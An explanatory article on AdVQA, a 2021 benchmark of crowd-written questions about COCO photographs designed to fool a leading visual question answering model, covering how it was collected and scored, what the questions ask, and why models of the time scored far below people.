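# AdVQA: human-adversarial visual question answering

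## Why was a new test of visual question answering needed in 2021?

By 2021, AI models that answer questions about images scored nearly as well as people on the field's standard test, yet a crowd worker still needed only a few minutes to write a question that one got wrong. AdVQA (Adversarial VQA) is a set of 46,807 questions about photographs for testing such models. People wrote each question to make one of the best models of the day answer wrongly, and other people checked the result. Sheng, Singh and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, presented the set in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference.

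Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. *VQA*, by Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), gave the task its usual form, with open-ended questions and answers of a word or two. They had in mind uses such as helping visually impaired people, and short answers also let a computer do the marking.

Sheng and colleagues give the example of a photograph of two cats and a television. Three models (VisualBERT, ViLBERT and UniT) all count the cats correctly. When asked the brand of the television, which is an LG, one model answers Sony and the other two answer Samsung. Both brands are reasonable guesses for someone who hasn't seen the photograph, and VQA researchers had worried about this kind of guessing for years.

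### Guessing without looking

The 2015 dataset contained 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs from COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday scenes. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, showed that a system could answer many of these questions correctly without looking at the photograph. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was the right answer to 39% of those that began "How many". A system that always answered "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" would score 87%. Part of the cause was that the question writers could see the photograph, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless there is one.

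VQA v2 added a second photograph for each question. A worker saw the question, its answer for the original photograph and 24 similar photographs, and picked one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten more people then answered the question for the new photograph. A model that uses only the question gives the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong. VQA v2 has about 1.1 million image-question pairs and became the standard VQA dataset.

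The balancing was incomplete. The workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the majority answer for the new photograph was the same as for the old one. Goyal and colleagues also trained a model without images. It scored 48.21% on the original data and 43.01% when they trained and tested it on the balanced data, which is still high for a model that can't use the photograph.

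### How an answer gets its score

People disagree about answers, even right ones. One person writes "white" where another writes "tan" or "off-white". VQA accuracy deals with this by collecting ten human answers to every question and giving partial credit. If n of the ten people gave the model's answer, the short formula is

accuracy = min(n/3, 1)

so three matching people earn full marks and one earns a third. The official code does something slightly different, according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*. It leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. When n people gave the answer, n of those ten sets are missing one of them, which gives

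accuracy = (n/10) · min((n−1)/3, 1) + ((10−n)/10) · min(n/3, 1)

An answer scores 30% if it matches one annotator's answer, 60% if it matches two, 90% if it matches three and 100% if it matches four or more. This method is meant to score machines the same way as people, since one annotator's answer can only be compared with the other nine annotators' answers.

The code puts everything in lower case, drops articles and turns number words into digits, then requires an exact match. Agrawal and colleagues rejected softer measures of similarity because those tend to rate words like "left" and "right" as similar.

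Human accuracy on VQA v2 is 80.78% on test-dev, the portion of the test data that researchers use for trial runs. The missing 19 points come largely from disagreement among annotators rather than from clear mistakes. A model can therefore exceed human accuracy without seeing any better than a person does, just by learning which wording most annotators prefer.

### Six years of rising scores

VQA had an annual challenge at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The 2016 edition used the original dataset and the next five used VQA v2, according to VQA's *Visual Question Answering Workshop* page. Most of the scores below come from *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) and *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021). The table shows the trend more reliably than the exact gaps, because the scores come from different portions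 of VQA v2 and the later entries could combine many trained models.

| Year | System | VQA accuracy (%) | Portion of VQA v2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Simple network joining image and question | 51.62 | validation | Goyal and colleagues |
| 2016 | MCB, challenge winner | 59.14 | validation | Goyal and colleagues |
| 2017 | BUTD, challenge winner | 65.32 | test-dev | Singh and colleagues |
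| 2018 | Pythia, challenge winner | 68.49 | test-dev | Singh and colleagues |
| 2019 | MCAN | 75.23 | test-standard | Yan and colleagues |
| 2021 | Challenge winner | 79.34 | test-standard | Yan and colleagues |
| November 2021 | AliceMind-MMU | 81.26 | test-standard | Yan and colleagues |
| | Humans | 80.83 | test-standard | Yan and colleagues |

AliceMind-MMU, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the first system to pass the human score on the challenge's leaderboard. Its main part pooled the votes of 46 models, and Alibaba's researchers added one component for reading text and another for reading clocks. Their best single model scored 77.61%.

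The same paper has some of the best evidence that the overall score hid specific weaknesses. Yan and colleagues sorted 1,000 validation questions by the ability each one required. On the 74 questions that required reading text in the image, their system scored 52.03% and people scored 76.62%. A gap of almost 25 points on 7% of the questions lowers the overall score by less than two points, which good results elsewhere easily make up. They also collected the questions on which their base model had very low confidence and grouped them by similarity. About 26% of these were about words on things like signs and shirts, 15% were about numbers on vehicles, 12% involved counting and 10% asked for the time on a clock. A model could be very bad at all of these and still do well on VQA v2, because such questions are a small part of the dataset.

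### Tests for one weakness at a time

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) pointed out that even after the balancing of VQA v2, common answers in the training data were still common in the test data, so a model could still raise its score by memorising them. They reshuffled the data into a new version, VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They grouped questions that shared the same opening words and answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went together if both answers were "white". They then put each group entirely into training or entirely into testing. In the version built from the original dataset, the most common answer to "what sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing.

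Scores fell sharply between VQA v2 and the reshuffled version. MCB, the 2016 challenge winner, dropped from 59.71% to 36.33%. A question-only model dropped from 43.01% to 15.95%, which suggests that most of its original score had come from memorised answer frequencies.

TextVQA, the dataset that Singh and colleagues introduced, addressed a different fault, which was models' difficulty with reading text in images. All of its 45,336 questions, on 28,408 images, require reading, such as the number on a licence plate. An earlier study had found that up to 21% of the questions visually impaired people asked about their surroundings involved text. VQA models of the time struggled with such questions partly because they usually chose from a fixed list of frequent answers (AliceMind-MMU's main component had 3,129), which was unlikely to include the words on a random shop sign. Singh and colleagues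 therefore built a model that could copy words from the output of an optical character recognition (OCR) system, which turns text in an image into characters.

There were many other tests of this kind, for instance on reworded questions, logical combinations of questions and outside knowledge. They are useful, but researchers build each one around a particular fault they already suspect, so faults that nobody has thought of get no dataset. Sheng and colleagues wanted something "more holistic and general", so they let people ask a working model whatever they liked until it failed.

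### People against a working model

In human-adversarial collection, people look for test questions that a working model gets wrong. VQA used a weak form of this from the start, as its 2015 instructions told question writers to try to stump a "smart robot". Sheng and colleagues describe their method as a way to make sure that the best models of the day cannot answer the questions. With a real model in the loop, writers see its answer at once and can try again.

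The method came from research on text. For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) had trivia enthusiasts write 1,213 quiz questions while watching a model's guesses change. The questions were no harder for people, who answered 89.7% correctly, compared with 84.2% of standard questions. But the accuracy of a model the writers had not targeted fell from 54.1% to 32.4%. The effect did not always carry over, since questions written against a neural network lowered the accuracy of other neural networks but had little effect on a search-based system.

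Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, turned the idea into a repeated procedure. Their task was natural language inference, or deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Writers were given a passage and one of these labels, and wrote statements until the model chose the wrong label or they ran out of tries. Other people checked the apparent errors. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and started again. Over three rounds, 9.52% of examples were confirmed model errors. Nie and colleagues argued that a test updated as models improve would not become too easy, as fixed tests do.

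In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) studied how a model's strength affects the questions people write to fool it. Annotators wrote questions about a passage of text against three successively stronger models, and fooled them 59.4%, 47.1% and 44.0% of the time. The questions also got harder for people. Human scores, measured by word overlap with the original answer, fell from 78.5 on questions written against the weakest model to 73.7 on those written against the strongest.

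Dynabench, the platform on which Sheng and colleagues collected AdVQA, grew out of this work. It is an open-source website where people try to fool live models and others check the attempts that succeed. Facebook AI Research ran it, with collaborators at several universities and the Alan Turing Institute. It launched with four tasks, all in English text. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a later extension for setting up new tasks on the platform.

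Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, made the general case for testing this way. Models were passing human scores on new language benchmarks within a few years, yet they still failed on simple examples. An ordinary test set measures the average case, but they argued that the worst case matters more for a system that deals with people in critical settings, and that people actively looking for failures will get closer to it. They also proposed a measure that should be lower for better models, the validated error rate, which is the share of all submitted examples that other people confirm as model errors.

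Kiela and colleagues acknowledged several problems with adversarial tests. Questions written to fool a machine may not resemble the ones people normally ask. Writers may focus on the quirks of one model, and the questions may not stay hard for future models. The method is also expensive. Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 per example, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two ordinary datasets of the same kind. Kiela and colleagues advised using adversarial tests alongside ordinary ones, and Sheng and colleagues likewise ask researchers to keep reporting VQA v2 scores.

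In computer vision, "adversarial" more often refers to an attacker changing a model's prediction by adding noise to an image's pixels that is too faint for a person to notice. In AdVQA, the attacker controls only the question, which a person must be able to answer by looking at the unaltered photograph. Breaking a model with pixel noise takes the right tools, but an ordinary user could run into the failure with the television by accident.

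Sheng and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first work to explore a human-adversarial benchmark for images and language. They credit earlier work of this type on text, and one dataset that combined language with video. They also mention AVQA, a concurrent project on the same problem that used images from a different source, which its creators released jointly with AdVQA.

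## How were the AdVQA questions written and checked, and what do they ask?

Sheng and colleagues built AdVQA in three phases: writing the questions, checking them and collecting answers. The question writers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

### The model to beat

The workers' opponent was MoViE+MCAN, which won the VQA Challenge in 2020. MCAN is a general VQA model from 2019. MoViE is a counting module that Nguyen, Goswami and Chen (2020), in *MoVie*, designed to plug into such models. VQA models of the time usually condensed the image into a single vector before combining it with the question, and many looked only at a selection of regions. Neither habit suits counting, which requires a search of the whole image. MoViE keeps a grid of vectors, one for each area of the image, and adjusts every one of them to the question:

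v′ = v + Wᵀ(v ⊗ Δγ)

Here v is the vector for one area, Δγ is a vector computed from the question, ⊗ multiplies the two entry by entry, and W is a matrix of learned weights. The module repeats this in four blocks, one after another, and averages the result over the whole image.

On its own, MoViE answered 64.0% of a set of counting questions from VQA v2 correctly, compared with 60.3% for the best earlier system. It still got more than a third of these ordinary counting questions wrong, so workers looking for weak spots could find them easily.

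Sheng and colleagues put one MoViE+MCAN model in the loop, trained on data that excluded the photographs for AdVQA's validation questions.

### From a question to a confirmed failure

Sheng and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States who had at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Each worker read 11 examples of valid and invalid questions and then took a seven-question quiz. For each quiz item, they judged either whether an answer was right for a given photograph or whether a question was valid. Passing required "more than 6 out of 7", which means all seven, but workers who failed got an explanation and a second try with similar items.

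The worker then saw a COCO photograph, with a magnifier for small details, and typed a question. The model answered at once. If the answer was wrong, the worker reported a success and was done with that photograph. If it was right, the worker tried another question, and could stop after ten questions. Workers could also skip a photograph after three failed attempts, because some photographs give people little to ask about.

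At this stage, only the worker who asked the question had judged the model's answer to be wrong. Workers earned a bonus for fooling the model, so they had a reason to exaggerate, and they could easily beat any model by asking something with no clear answer. Sheng and colleagues therefore paid the bonus only if two other workers confirmed that the model was wrong and the question was valid.

The checkers saw the image, the question and the model's answer. If they disagreed, a third person decided. A question was valid if the image was necessary and sufficient for answering it. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because nobody needs an image to answer it. "What is the person doing?" is invalid if the image shows nobody, or several people doing different things.

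When Sheng and colleagues later reviewed 50 validation questions by hand, they found that five required some outside knowledge. The checkers therefore seem to have counted a photograph as "sufficient" if someone with ordinary knowledge of the world could answer the question from it.

In the last phase, ten people typed a short answer to each question without seeing the model's answer. They could also tick "unanswerable", though the instructions told them to do so sparingly. Sheng and colleagues planted among the real questions some with one known, unambiguous answer, and barred anyone who failed this test three times.

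Some doubtful questions still passed the checks. In the validation set, "unanswerable" is the most common answer to questions that don't call for a number or a yes or no.

### How often the model failed

Workers submitted 208,932 questions and claimed that 85,537 of them (40.94%) had fooled the model. The checkers confirmed 75,571, which gives a validated error rate of 36.17%. They rejected about 12% of the claims, so the workers' reports were fairly reliable.

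A confirmed success took an average of 5.33 tries (median 4) and 203 seconds (median 107). The average number of tries is hard to reconcile with the totals, because 208,932 questions for 75,571 successes is only about 2.8 questions each. Sheng and colleagues do not explain the difference. The validated error rate is safer to use because it follows directly from the counts.

They then sampled the confirmed questions at random to even out the contributions of different workers. This left two questions for each of 5,000 validation photographs and one for each of 36,807 test photographs, or 46,807 in all. Sheng and colleagues' June 2021 preprint describes an earlier version of the dataset with 28,522 questions, so its question counts and scores differ from those in the NeurIPS paper.

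AdVQA has no training set. The Adversarial VQA website, which hosts the data, lists 100,000 answers, ten for each validation question, and none for the test questions. Hugging Face's *adVQA loading script* also supplies answers only for the validation questions. It lists the licence as CC BY-NC 4.0, which prohibits commercial use.

### Are image models easier to fool than text models?

Sheng and colleagues compared their 36.17% with the 9.52% for Adversarial NLI and concluded that fooling models is "a lot easier for VQA than for NLI". The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the two tasks differ too much.

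AdVQA's writers could ask anything about the photograph, whereas writers for Adversarial NLI had to fit their statements to a given passage and label. A VQA model is also less likely to be right by chance, because it usually selects from thousands of answers, while an NLI model has only three labels.

The 9.52% also includes two rounds against models that Nie and colleagues had already strengthened. The rate was 18.33% in the first round, then 8.07% and 8.60%. AdVQA had a single round, against a model trained on ordinary questions, so 18.33% is the fairer comparison, and it narrows the gap from nearly four times to about two. The first-round NLI model took fewer tries to fool than AdVQA's model, 3.4 on average, but Nie and colleagues stopped writers after five tries in that round, which lowers the average.

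Kiela and colleagues warn that these rates "are not necessarily comparable across tasks", because the interfaces and the models differ. Their overview of Dynabench gives a rate of 33.24% for NLI over four rounds, but doesn't explain why this differs from the earlier 9.52%. The rates for the other three text tasks run from 33.74% to 43.90%, and AdVQA's rate falls within that range. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that ordinary crowd workers could fool a leading VQA model about once in every three questions.

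### How a wrong answer can earn credit

The checkers judged an answer either right or wrong, whereas VQA accuracy allows partial credit, so the two methods can disagree.

One of the examples that Sheng and colleagues print asks, "How many people can be seen in the room?" Five annotators answered 6, three answered 7, one answered 5 and one answered 8. Under VQA's official averaging, three of the ten sets of nine annotators lack one of the people who answered "7", so they contain two matches and score 2/3. The other seven sets contain all three matches and score 1. The average is

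(3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 0.9

Only one person answered "5". The set that leaves out that person's answer scores 0 and the other nine sets score 1/3 each, so "5" gets an average of 0.3. "8" also gets 0.3, and "6" gets 1.

If the model had answered 7, two checkers who each counted six people would have marked it wrong, and the question would have entered AdVQA as a confirmed failure. But the same answer would then have scored 90%. This is one reason the model in the loop scores above zero on a set made entirely of its own mistakes. When Sheng and colleagues tested it on questions where all the annotators agreed, its accuracy was only 0.15% on the validation set and 0.18% on the test set.

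Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, criticised VQA accuracy for ignoring which answer was most popular. An answer with four votes gets full marks even if the other six people agreed on something else. Part of their alternative divides an answer's votes by the votes for the most popular answer. In the room example, "7" would get 3/5, or 0.6, and "5" would get 0.2. That seems closer to what the annotators thought, but it would still give partial credit to answers the checkers had rejected.

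Another example in the paper shows that the scoring can also be harsh. Asked what is on a stovetop, four people wrote "kettle", three "teapot", two "tea kettle" and one "right". A model that answered "tea kettle" would get 60%, although it means the same as "kettle". The answer "right", which looks like a slip, would get 30%.

AdVQA seems to have fewer questions than VQA v2 on which annotators' answers vary widely, but no more on which they all agree. Sheng and colleagues report that at least three people gave the same answer to 97.8% of AdVQA's validation questions, compared with 93.4% for VQA v2. All ten annotators agreed on 27.8% of the AdVQA questions. Jolly and colleagues found full agreement on 33% of VQA v2 questions, though they may have cleaned up the answers differently.

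### What the questions ask

The workers had no instructions to target any particular weakness, so the mix of questions is itself evidence of where they found the model weak. Sheng and colleagues compare it with VQA v2:

| | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, test data (%) | 38.36 | 23.22 |
| Number questions, test data (%) | 12.31 | 35.73 |
| Other questions, test data (%) | 49.33 | 41.05 |
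| Average question length (words) | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Distinct answers that occur only once, validation data (%) | 56.2 | 75.4 |

Number questions are almost three times as common in AdVQA as in VQA v2, even though the workers faced a model with a module built for counting. In the validation set, 27.92% of questions begin with "How many". Of the 15 questions that workers repeated most often word for word, nine ask for a count of things like people, chairs, pillows, ears and fingers, three ask for the time, and one asks what a sign says.

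The questions are longer partly because workers had to be specific. In a photograph of a crowd, for example, they had to make clear which person they meant.

Sheng and colleagues argue that the questions are natural despite their variety, and point to the examples printed in the paper. A person might well ask "Which hands does he have bracelets on?" It is harder to imagine someone asking "How many ears are visible", which is among the most repeated questions in the set, except to fool a model.

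Reading text is the other large theme, but its share is uncertain. Sheng and colleagues ran Rosetta, an OCR system, on the validation images and checked whether each question's answer appeared in the text it found, allowing for one wrong character. They found a match for 11.1% of the questions. Of the 50 questions they examined by hand, 16 (32%) required reading or understanding text. The automatic check would miss words that Rosetta failed to read and answers that depend on text without repeating it, so the true share is probably above 11.1%.

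However, the sample of 50 is weak evidence for anything more exact. Seventeen of its questions required understanding position and ten required colour, but only one required counting objects. If more than a quarter of all validation questions begin with "how many", a random 50 should contain about 14 of them. That gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so either the sample was not representative or the researchers defined counting very narrowly.

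### Rare answers and a fixed vocabulary

Sheng and colleagues report that 52.6% of AdVQA's answers never occur in the VQA v2 training set. This seems to contradict their finding that a standard VQA v2 vocabulary, the fixed list of answers from which a model chooses, is enough for 87.2% of the validation questions.

The figures probably differ because the 52.6% counts distinct answers and the 87.2% counts questions. "No" and the name on a boat each count as one distinct answer, although "no" answers hundreds of questions and the boat's name may answer only one.

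The other published figures fit this reading. In the validation set, 1,930 answers occur only once and make up 75.4% of the distinct answers, so the 10,000 questions have about 2,560 distinct answers. If 52.6% of these distinct answers were new, there would be about 1,350 new ones. Most would belong to one question each, so they would affect roughly 13% or 14% of the questions, leaving about 87% answerable with the old vocabulary.

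As Sheng and colleagues conclude, a limited vocabulary is therefore not the main obstacle. But it does make some questions impossible to answer correctly. In two of the paper's examples, all ten annotators read the same word in the photograph, "pub" in one and "sanssouci" on the side of a boat in the other. Neither word is in the vocabulary, so a model limited to it would score zero on both questions, however well it could read.

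### Whose questions are missing

All the questions are in English, and most of the annotators were based in the United States. Sheng and colleagues expect the images and questions to contain social biases, which models trained on such data are likely to amplify.

Another limit of AdVQA is that it doesn't draw on visually impaired people, whom VQA is often supposed to help. Its photographs are mostly consumer pictures from the web, and sighted people wrote its questions while looking at them. Sheng and colleagues contrast this with VizWiz, a dataset of photographs that visually impaired people took and the questions they asked about them in daily life. Annotators agree much less often on VizWiz, where Jolly and colleagues found that all ten gave the same answer to only 3% of questions.

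AdVQA's validity rule widens this difference, because its checkers were meant to remove questions that can't be answered from the image. A blind person who photographs a tin to find out what is in it cannot check whether the label is in the picture. If it isn't, a useful system has to recognise that the photograph doesn't show the answer and say so.

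## How did the models of 2021 score, and why did they fail?

Sheng and colleagues tested a wide range of VQA models on AdVQA, and all of them scored more than 50 points below people.

The AdVQA paper started from published models that already had some training on images, text or both. It fine-tuned them (trained them further) on questions from VQA v2, leaving out the photographs that AdVQA's validation questions are about. For most models, it added questions from another dataset, Visual Genome, about photographs already in the training data. It used the settings that each model's creators recommended and averaged the scores from three training runs with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the training examples. None of the models in this comparison trained on AdVQA, but the paper used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the best-scoring checkpoint (a saved version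 of the model) from each run.

VisualBERT, ViLBERT, ViLT, UNITER and VILLA were pretrained on images and text together, mostly on photographs paired with captions. MMBT, UniT and MoViE+MCAN started from parts trained separately on images or text. M4C, designed for TextVQA, also receives the words that an OCR system finds in the photograph.

Sheng and colleagues compared these models with much simpler systems. BERT, a language model, takes only the question as input, and ResNet-152 takes only the image. The per-type majority baseline always answers "no" to yes/no questions, "2" to number questions and "unanswerable" to everything else.

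| System | VQA v2, test-dev (%) | AdVQA, test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80.78 | 89.01 |
| UNITER-Large | 73.58 | 29.66 |
| VILLA-Large | 72.02 | 28.59 |
| VisualBERT | 70.40 | 31.96 |
| M4C, trained on VQA v2 | 67.66 | 36.57 |
| UniT | 64.34 | 32.12 |
| BERT (question only) | 43.59 | 30.24 |
| Per-type majority | – | 31.86 |
| Model in the loop (MoViE+MCAN) | 73.58 | 13.89 |
| MoViE+MCAN, retrained | 69.81 | 30.02 |

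UNITER-Large scores about 7 points below people on VQA v2 and 59 points below them on AdVQA. People do better on AdVQA than on VQA v2, which surprised Sheng and colleagues. They suggest that the annotators may have worked differently, that the difference may be statistical noise, or that the questions may be more specific because their writers had to decide clearly whether the model had failed. The checking phase probably raised the human score too, because a question people disagree on is less likely to get two votes that the model was wrong.

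A high score on VQA v2 did not predict a high score on AdVQA. Among the ten multimodal entries without OCR, the four with the highest VQA v2 scores (the two sizes of UNITER and of VILLA) have the four lowest AdVQA scores. According to the supplement, these four were also the only models that Sheng and colleagues didn't train with their own software framework, so the difference could come from the set-up rather than from adapting too closely to VQA v2.

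Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 language models in turn to filter the easy examples out of ordinary test sets. The filtered tests were harder for nearly all models, but the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. This is a more general reason to distrust the AdVQA ranking, since its ten scores lie within five points of each other and a different model in the loop could easily have reordered them.

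### Did the models really lose to simple baselines?

Leaving out the model in the loop, the final results include twelve multimodal entries. Seven beat BERT, which sees only the question, and five beat the per-type majority baseline. This only partly supports Sheng and colleagues' statement that most multimodal models could not beat BERT or the per-type majority baseline, since most did beat BERT.

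UniT, ViLBERT and VisualBERT beat the per-type majority by only 0.26 points or less, and UniT's score varied by about 0.2 points between seeds. M4C did better, beating the per-type majority by 4.7 points and BERT by 6.3. A second version of M4C, trained only on questions about text in images, beat them by 2.0 and 3.6 points respectively.

The per-type majority baseline also has advantages over the models. It is given the type of every question, and it uses the most common answers in AdVQA's own validation set, whereas the models learned which answers are common from VQA v2. One of its three answers, "unanswerable", is not in the vocabulary the models used. That answer alone adds roughly 3.6 points to the baseline's score, which is more than its lead over five of the seven entries it beats.

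None of this makes the models look good. People score 89%, and a model that looks at the photograph should do far better than a rule with three answers. But "worse than always guessing" is a misleading summary, and the scores for each type of question show where it goes wrong:

| System | Yes/no (%) | Number (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (question only) | 67.25 | 30.27 | 14.39 |
| Per-type majority | 65.87 | 35.55 | 8.83 |
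| ResNet-152 (image only) | 65.72 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| M4C, trained on VQA v2 | 64.66 | 38.01 | 21.62 |
| ViLBERT | 57.09 | 35.19 | 20.00 |
| VisualBERT | 56.77 | 37.06 | 21.23 |
| MoViE+MCAN, retrained | 50.42 | 34.53 | 19.26 |

At least one of VisualBERT's reported figures is probably wrong. Its scores on the three question types, weighted by each type's share of the questions, average about 35%, but its reported totals are 31.96% on the test set and 28.09% on the validation set. ViLBERT's scores by type are similar and fit its validation total, so the pattern across question types doesn't depend on VisualBERT.

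All four multimodal models in the table beat BERT on number questions and on "other" questions, where the image helps. They score lower than BERT only on yes/no questions.

### Why "no" beats VisualBERT

On yes/no questions, which are supposed to be the easy ones, always answering "no" scores 65.87%, nine points more than VisualBERT. Much of that gap could come from how the dataset was collected, though this is an inference that Sheng and colleagues did not test.

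AdVQA contains only questions that the model in the loop got wrong. Yes/no questions have only two sensible answers, so another model gets one right when it disagrees with the model in the loop. Its score on these questions is therefore close to how often the two models disagree.

Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly. A is the model in the loop, so the test includes only the 200 questions that A got wrong. B's score on the test depends on how many of A's mistakes it shares, even though its accuracy on the full 1,000 questions stays at 80%. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, it gets 160 of the 200 right and scores 80%. If it shares half of A's mistakes, it scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin. If it shares all of them, it scores zero.

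On this reading, VisualBERT and ViLBERT repeated about 43% of the yes/no mistakes made by the model in the loop, and the retrained copy of MoViE+MCAN repeated about half. The retrained copy, which is most like the model in the loop, has the lowest score in the table, as the argument implies.

"No" does well for the same reason. If "no" is the right answer to about two thirds of these questions, then the model in the loop must usually have failed by answering "yes". Models trained on the same data seem to make the same mistake. One example in the paper is "Did someone else take this picture?" The right answer is "no", but VisualBERT, ViLBERT and UniT all answered "yes". ResNet-152, which isn't given the question, scores almost the same as the always-"no" rule and close to zero on everything else, so it probably answers "no" to nearly everything.

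Sheng and colleagues report in the supplement that BERT answered "no" to 66.6% of yes/no questions, compared with 54.1% for VisualBERT, and conclude that BERT picks up the biases in the dataset. But if BERT had distributed its "no" answers at random, it would have scored only about 55%. It scored 67.25%, so the wording of the questions must have revealed some of the answers.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, makes the general version of this argument about tests for language models. If a test set contains only one model's failures, models similar enough to it should also do very badly, "regardless of their ability". Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such sets are meaningless as measures of what models can do.

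That goes too far for AdVQA as a whole. Models can make the same mistakes because they share a real weakness, such as a habit of answering "yes". The argument is also much weaker where there are many possible answers. If the model in the loop misread a shop sign, another model gains little by giving a different answer, because it still has to find the right one. VisualBERT and ViLBERT score only about 20% on these other questions, which make up 41% of the test set. Even a perfect score on the yes/no questions would add only about ten points to their totals, leaving them more than 40 points below people.

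### The model in the loop and its retrained copy

The model in the loop scores 13.89% on a set made of its own failures. Nearly all of that score is partial credit for answers that a few annotators also gave. More surprisingly, the same architecture scores 30.02% after Sheng and colleagues retrained it with other seeds, which is about as well as completely different models do.

Sheng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the annotators "overfit to the model instance", so some of the questions exploit accidents of a single training run. In that case, about 16 points of the deficit of the model in the loop come from that run rather than from the model's design. This could happen even if the workers never learned the model's quirks. If the model's answers to hard questions vary between training runs, the dataset keeps only the questions that this run got wrong, and a new run will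 get some of them right.

The other explanation is that Sheng and colleagues chose each model's checkpoints by their scores on AdVQA's validation questions. They could not do this for the model in the loop because those questions did not exist yet. This would mean that 30.02% and the scores of all the other models are somewhat inflated. The retrained copy scores almost four points lower on VQA v2 than the model in the loop, which is consistent with choosing its checkpoints for AdVQA rather than VQA v2.

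The first explanation probably accounts for most of the gap. VisualBERT gained only 7.5 points when Sheng and colleagues trained it on the validation questions, so using those questions just to pick a checkpoint is unlikely to have added 16. Bartolo and colleagues found the same effect for questions about text, in an experiment that isolates it better. They retrained each model in their loop ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The retrained versions of BERT gave exactly the right answer 19.7% of the time on questions that the original had got entirely wrong. For RoBERTa, the strongest model, the figure was 15.7%. They suggested putting several models in the loop to reduce the dependence on any one.

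Sheng and colleagues contrast their result with Adversarial NLI, where the whole class of models was affected. The method may explain the difference. In the second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues used an ensemble, a group of models, so an example that exploited the quirks of one member was less likely to succeed. These models still scored well below the 33% expected from guessing on their own rounds, and Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses common to that kind of model. AdVQA's questions were written against a single trained model, so they were more likely to exploit quirks of that model alone.

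Phang and colleagues tested other language models on the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI. Most scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa, the type of model in the loop, did much worse. They studied only two such datasets and drew no firm conclusion about collecting data this way, but they advise against using the model in the loop to measure how hard a test is. For AdVQA, that means ignoring that model's 13.89% and treating roughly 30% as the starting point, since a different copy of the same model can score that much without being any better.

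Sheng and colleagues argue that the questions mostly reveal the shortcomings of VQA methods in general, because every model does badly. The retrained copy's total score partly supports this. It falls in the middle of the range, so apart from the yes/no questions, the questions don't seem to be harder for its design than for others.

### Six proposed causes

Sheng and colleagues attribute the low scores to six causes: the models can't read text, can't count, are biased towards the questions and answers of VQA v2, lack outside knowledge, don't know rare concepts, and combine image and language poorly. They don't estimate how much each cause contributes, and the evidence is much stronger for some causes than for others.

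The main evidence that reading matters is that M4C comes first despite being smaller than many of its rivals. But it beats ViLBERT by only 1.6 points and VisualBERT by 0.4 on "other" questions, which include most of those about signs, names and brands. On yes/no questions, few of which should require reading, it leads both by more than seven points. These questions account for about half of its overall lead over ViLBERT, and M4C may do better on them simply because it makes different mistakes from the model in the loop.

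The version of M4C trained only on questions about text is better evidence. It scores just 32.89% on VQA v2 but 33.84% on AdVQA, higher than any multimodal model without OCR. However, its unusual training could also have led it to make unusual mistakes. Running M4C without its OCR input would help check this, but Sheng and colleagues report no such test. Reading is clearly part of the problem, since at least a tenth of the questions involve text, but we can't tell from M4C's score how large a part.

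There is fairly direct evidence that the models count poorly. They answer number questions, most of which ask "how many", about as well as a rule that always answers "2". M4C scores highest in the table, at 38.01%, against 35.55% for the rule. Selection lowers these scores too, because the set leaves out every count that the model in the loop got right, but a model that could count reliably would still beat the rule by a wider margin.

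Sheng and colleagues tested only one of the six explanations experimentally, the models' bias towards VQA v2. They trained VisualBERT and ViLBERT further on AdVQA's 10,000 validation questions, which raised VisualBERT's test score from 31.96% to 39.49% and ViLBERT's from 32.01% to 38.11%. The models therefore failed partly because they were unfamiliar with this kind of question.

It is less clear what the models learned from the extra training. They could have learned to count and read a little better, or just that "no" is usually the right answer to AdVQA's yes/no questions. Always answering "no" to these questions would raise VisualBERT's score by about two points, so that alone doesn't explain a gain of 7.5 points. VisualBERT still scored almost 50 points below people.

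The evidence that models failed because they lacked outside knowledge is much weaker. It comes from the sample of 50 validation questions in Sheng and colleagues' supplement, where five questions needed such knowledge. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Sheng and colleagues did not compare the models' scores on these questions with their scores on others, so this cause is a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

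Rare concepts plausibly hurt the models too. Many of AdVQA's distinct answers never occur in the VQA v2 training data, and five of the 50 sampled questions required understanding uncommon objects. But the paper does not compare accuracy on rare and common answers, so it does not show that rarity is a cause.

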